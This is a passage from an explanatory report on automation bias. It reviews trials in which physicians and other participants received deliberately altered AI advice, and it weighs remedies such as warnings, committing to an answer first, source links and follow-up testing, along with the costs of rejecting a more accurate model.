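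Green's argument applies better to the VA than to *Mata*. Schwartz could have discovered the invented cases in minutes, so requiring him to check was reasonable. A VA reviewer had to judge whether a hospital could manage without a service, possibly in a few hours, and the VA cited that review when it defended the program. The VA could test its reviewers by planting known essential contracts in the munchable list and counting how many the reviewers remove.

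## Doctors and other people given wrong answers in trials

Researchers have already tested doctors in the way the VA could test its reviewers. They put deliberate errors into a model's advice and measure how the errors affect people's answers. Because they know which advice is wrong, they can also count the errors that people reject, which court databases and incident records leave out. But the researchers choose how much of the advice is wrong, so these trials don't show how often wrong advice reaches a patient.

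### Physicians in Pakistan

From June to August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual references and, if they chose, a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o on each case. Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

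Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received the errors. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unchanged recommendations and 76.1% in the group with errors.

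These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six recommendations given to the second group were unaltered. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the second group was right only about 62% of the time on the other three, and each wrong recommendation lowered the chance of a right diagnosis by about 29 percentage points. The physicians still got most of these cases right, though some may have done so because they never looked at the recommendation.

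The trial shows that the course wasn't enough. The course may have helped, but every participant had taken it, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. A course can teach doctors that models make mistakes, which corrects their estimate of the error rate, p, but it can't teach them which of today's six recommendations is wrong. A lawyer can look up a citation in two minutes, but no register lists the right diagnosis for each patient. To catch the error, a doctor has to know enough about the disease to reach a different conclusion, and doctors are probably most inclined to consult a model when they lack that knowledge.

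The trial's registration, reproduced by MedPath, lists other possible causes of deference in hospitals, including time pressure, fatigue and a sense that someone else shares the responsibility. The investigators wrote that list before they had any results, and the trial didn't test the causes separately.

Experience seems to help, at least with images. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, a smaller but still large drop.

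Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes that doctors wrote with and without a chatbot's help. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and the doctors' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. However, the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually agreed with the doctors. Researchers can't ethically plant errors in real patients' care to find out what happens when the chatbot is wrong.

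### Puzzles and "cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) counted how often people followed wrong advice on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In the first of three studies, 359 people each tried seven puzzles in a laboratory. A third worked alone, and the rest could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. People asked it about slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive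 surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

The 79.8% overreliance rate overstates the harm from the wrong advice, because many of the people who followed it would have made the same mistake without help. People who worked alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. When the chatbot was wrong, people with access to it, including those who didn't ask it, got 68.5% wrong. The wrong advice therefore caused about 14 extra errors per 100 puzzles.

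Access to the chatbot helped on average. People got 71.0% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, an average of about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. If their habits stayed the same, access would raise their average score as long as the chatbot was right more than 36% of the time. But access also made people overconfident. They rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without the chatbot, and their confidence did not fall significantly when they received more wrong answers.

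The second study tested time pressure. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut the accuracy of unaided answers from 46.9% to 32.6%, but people followed wrong advice at about the same rate, 72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without it. Time pressure may therefore make people worse at a task without making them more likely to follow wrong advice, although solving a timed puzzle is not much like working a hospital night shift.

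In the third study, Shaw and Nave paid about half of 450 online participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice when they asked for it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice when they asked for it | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Puzzles solved with no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
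| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback led people to reject more wrong advice and accept slightly more right advice, but they still followed wrong advice more than half the time. The gap between working alone and getting wrong advice from the chatbot also grew, from about 12 points to 19, though this comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. People seem to have thought harder about every puzzle, with or without the chatbot, and wrong advice hurt their performance at least as much as before.

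The study can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Feedback may be harder than money to provide at work. A programmer can run a test and see at once that a function fails, but a doctor who sends a patient home may never learn that the diagnosis was wrong.

### Answering first

An easier remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the model's. Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing functions of this sort in 2021 and found the trade-off described earlier, in that part of the benefit came from people relying less on the model in general.

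More recent trials with doctors are more encouraging about AI advice, but they don't settle whether doctors should get it before or after making their own diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared using AI for a first opinion with using it for a second opinion. Doctors made better diagnoses under both arrangements than with conventional resources alone, but neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI by itself.

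A doctor who answers before seeing the model's answer also leaves a record of any disagreement. If the doctor writes "pneumonia" and the model then suggests a clot in the lung, they can't both be right about the main cause, so the hospital knows the case needs another test. A doctor who reads the model's answer first may never think of pneumonia.

### Expressions of uncertainty and warnings

In 2024 Kim and colleagues found that when a model's answers included expressions of uncertainty such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the model less often and their own answers were more accurate. Such phrases are most useful if they appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones, because if every answer is hedged equally, people can't tell which ones to trust less.

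Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic-light-style signal for each recommendation. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

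The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because half of the recommendations were right, a warning that made physicians distrust everything would probably have lowered their scores on those cases. The overall gain suggests that any such loss was smaller than the benefit, but an average over all six cases can't show whether physicians used correct advice less. It also can't show whether the benchmark figure or the coloured signal caused the gain.

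The result may overstate how well the signal works. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, and three other models could probably recognise an error that no model had made. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the others may make it too, as the pooled code reviewers often seemed to. The signal would then be green despite the error. A trial using ChatGPT's natural errors would be a harder and more useful test.

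Another option is to withhold the model's answer when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which people miss a condition that is present. This may be because people take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, as in Skitka's omission errors. Selective prediction lowers reliance only on the withheld answers, some of which would have been right.

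### Explanations

People can still follow wrong advice when it comes with an explanation that gives them something to check. In Shaw and Nave's studies, the wrong answers came with explanations, and most people who read them followed the advice. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained errors.

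In the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, explanations reduced overreliance when they made a hard answer easier to check. Anyone can see whether a highlighted path through a maze crosses a wall. A paragraph on why a rash is probably rosacea may contain nothing the reader can test. If so, it works mainly as persuasion and increases reliance on the answer whether it is right or wrong. A useful medical explanation would name a finding that should be present if the diagnosis is right, so the doctor can look for it.

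### Source links

Links to sources should make checking easier, since the doctor can read a guideline instead of trusting the model's account of it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 exam-style questions alone. For each question, they then saw an answer and its sources from CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, whether or not they thought it was right, and could then change their own answer.

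The participants' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. How they judged the sources mattered a great deal.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

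In both situations, physicians relied on CORA more when a source seemed to support its answer. That was often reasonable, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who rated them found a supporting source and on 65.8% when they didn't. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians who had first answered correctly themselves gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases.

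The study doesn't show whether links raise or lower overreliance, because every physician saw them. Questions on which a wrong answer looks well supported may also be harder in other ways, and 23 cases is a small number. Still, a link to a real guideline isn't enough by itself, because the physician who opens it also has to notice if it concerns a different form of the disease.

### When the model is the better judge

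These remedies all aim to make people reject more wrong advice, but rejecting correct advice also does harm. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system simulates a panel of clinical experts. It decides what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests, and revises its hypotheses as results come in.

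*Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) reports a similar advantage in emergency rooms for o1-preview, a much older OpenAI model.

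In 1,000 cases as hard as the journal's, the system would make 830 correct diagnoses at its 83% rate, and the physicians would make 360 at their 36% rate. A rule that the physician's opinion always prevails could deprive up to 470 patients of a correct diagnosis, and some of them could die without the right treatment. The actual number would probably be lower, because the physicians in the study were generalists working alone, and hospitals usually send such cases to specialists or teams. The study also used simulated cases and didn't measure what happened to patients. Microsoft plans to test the system at a Boston hospital, where researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

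Doctors left some of this benefit unused even with older models. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked on written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. Some physicians may have rejected the model's better answer, while others may not have asked a question that would produce it. A patient would miss out on the better answer in both cases, but only the first is underreliance in the strict sense.

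When an AI system is rarely wrong, it can help doctors more often than it misleads them. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read lung samples with an AI system that was not a language model. Its prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). In 477 readings, the pathologists were wrong without the system and right with it. Even if every wrong prediction had misled them, they would have gained about four times as many right diagnoses as they lost.

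### What a reviewer can add

The counts that Chanda and colleagues published make it possible to compare their physicians with two other ways of choosing a final answer.

| Final answer | Right, out of 736 |
|---|---|
| The physician's, without CORA | 521 (70.8%) |
| The physician's, after seeing CORA | 608 (82.6%) |
| Always CORA's | 644 (87.5%) |
| The right one, whenever either had it | 692 (94.0%) |

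The physicians would have gotten more answers right by accepting every answer CORA gave. They gave up 17 right answers to follow CORA when it was wrong (overreliance), but failed to adopt 61 of its right answers when they were wrong themselves (underreliance). Even when no source seemed to support CORA, it was right in 50 of the 75 cases where only one of the two, CORA or the physician, was right. The comparison may favor CORA, because the questions came from public test sets that its model could have seen in training.

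Yet the physician correctly answered 48 questions that CORA got wrong. A reviewer who could recognise those errors, and accepted CORA's answers to the other questions, would raise CORA's accuracy from 87.5% to 94.0%. It is difficult to recognise them without also rejecting many correct answers.

Reviewers find it harder to improve on a model's diagnoses as the model gets more accurate. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 diagnoses from a model that is right 83% of the time. If the reviewer replaces 10% of the 830 right diagnoses with wrong ones, they must correct 83 of the 170 wrong diagnoses, almost half, to make up for it. If the model is right 98% of the time, there are only 20 wrong diagnoses to correct. A reviewer who replaces 3% of the right ones, about 29, with wrong ones leaves more errors than the model made, even if they correct all 20.

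A reviewer who diagnoses each case again and trusts their own conclusion is therefore likely to make a good model's diagnoses worse. Reviewers can help more when they have information the model didn't. In Microsoft's simulation, the system could request findings from a prepared case, but in a hospital, the blood test in the file may belong to another patient, or the patient may mention a herbal remedy only when a nurse asks. A doctor who notices this has a good reason to overrule the model, even if the model is usually better at diagnosis.

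When a doctor merely disagrees with the model, it is often better to order another test, because the result doesn't depend on the doctor's opinion or the model's answer. Suppose a $200 scan would expose 90% of wrong diagnoses, and treating the wrong disease would do the patient $20,000 of harm. If the model is wrong in 17% of cases, the scan prevents an average of 0.17 × 0.9 × $20,000 = $3,060 of harm. If the model is wrong in 1% of cases, the scan prevents $180 of harm on average, slightly less than its price, so the doctor should order it only when something about the case looks unusual or the treatment can't be undone.

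Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to check the model's answers. Shaw and Nave cite research reporting that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI during endoscopy, an examination of the inside of the body with a camera, can become worse at it without the AI. A hospital could slow this loss by having doctors diagnose some cases before they see the model's answer. It could also test its reviewers on these cases, but the model's answers would have to include surprising diagnoses that are right as well as plausible ones that are wrong, because a doctor tested only on planted errors could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.
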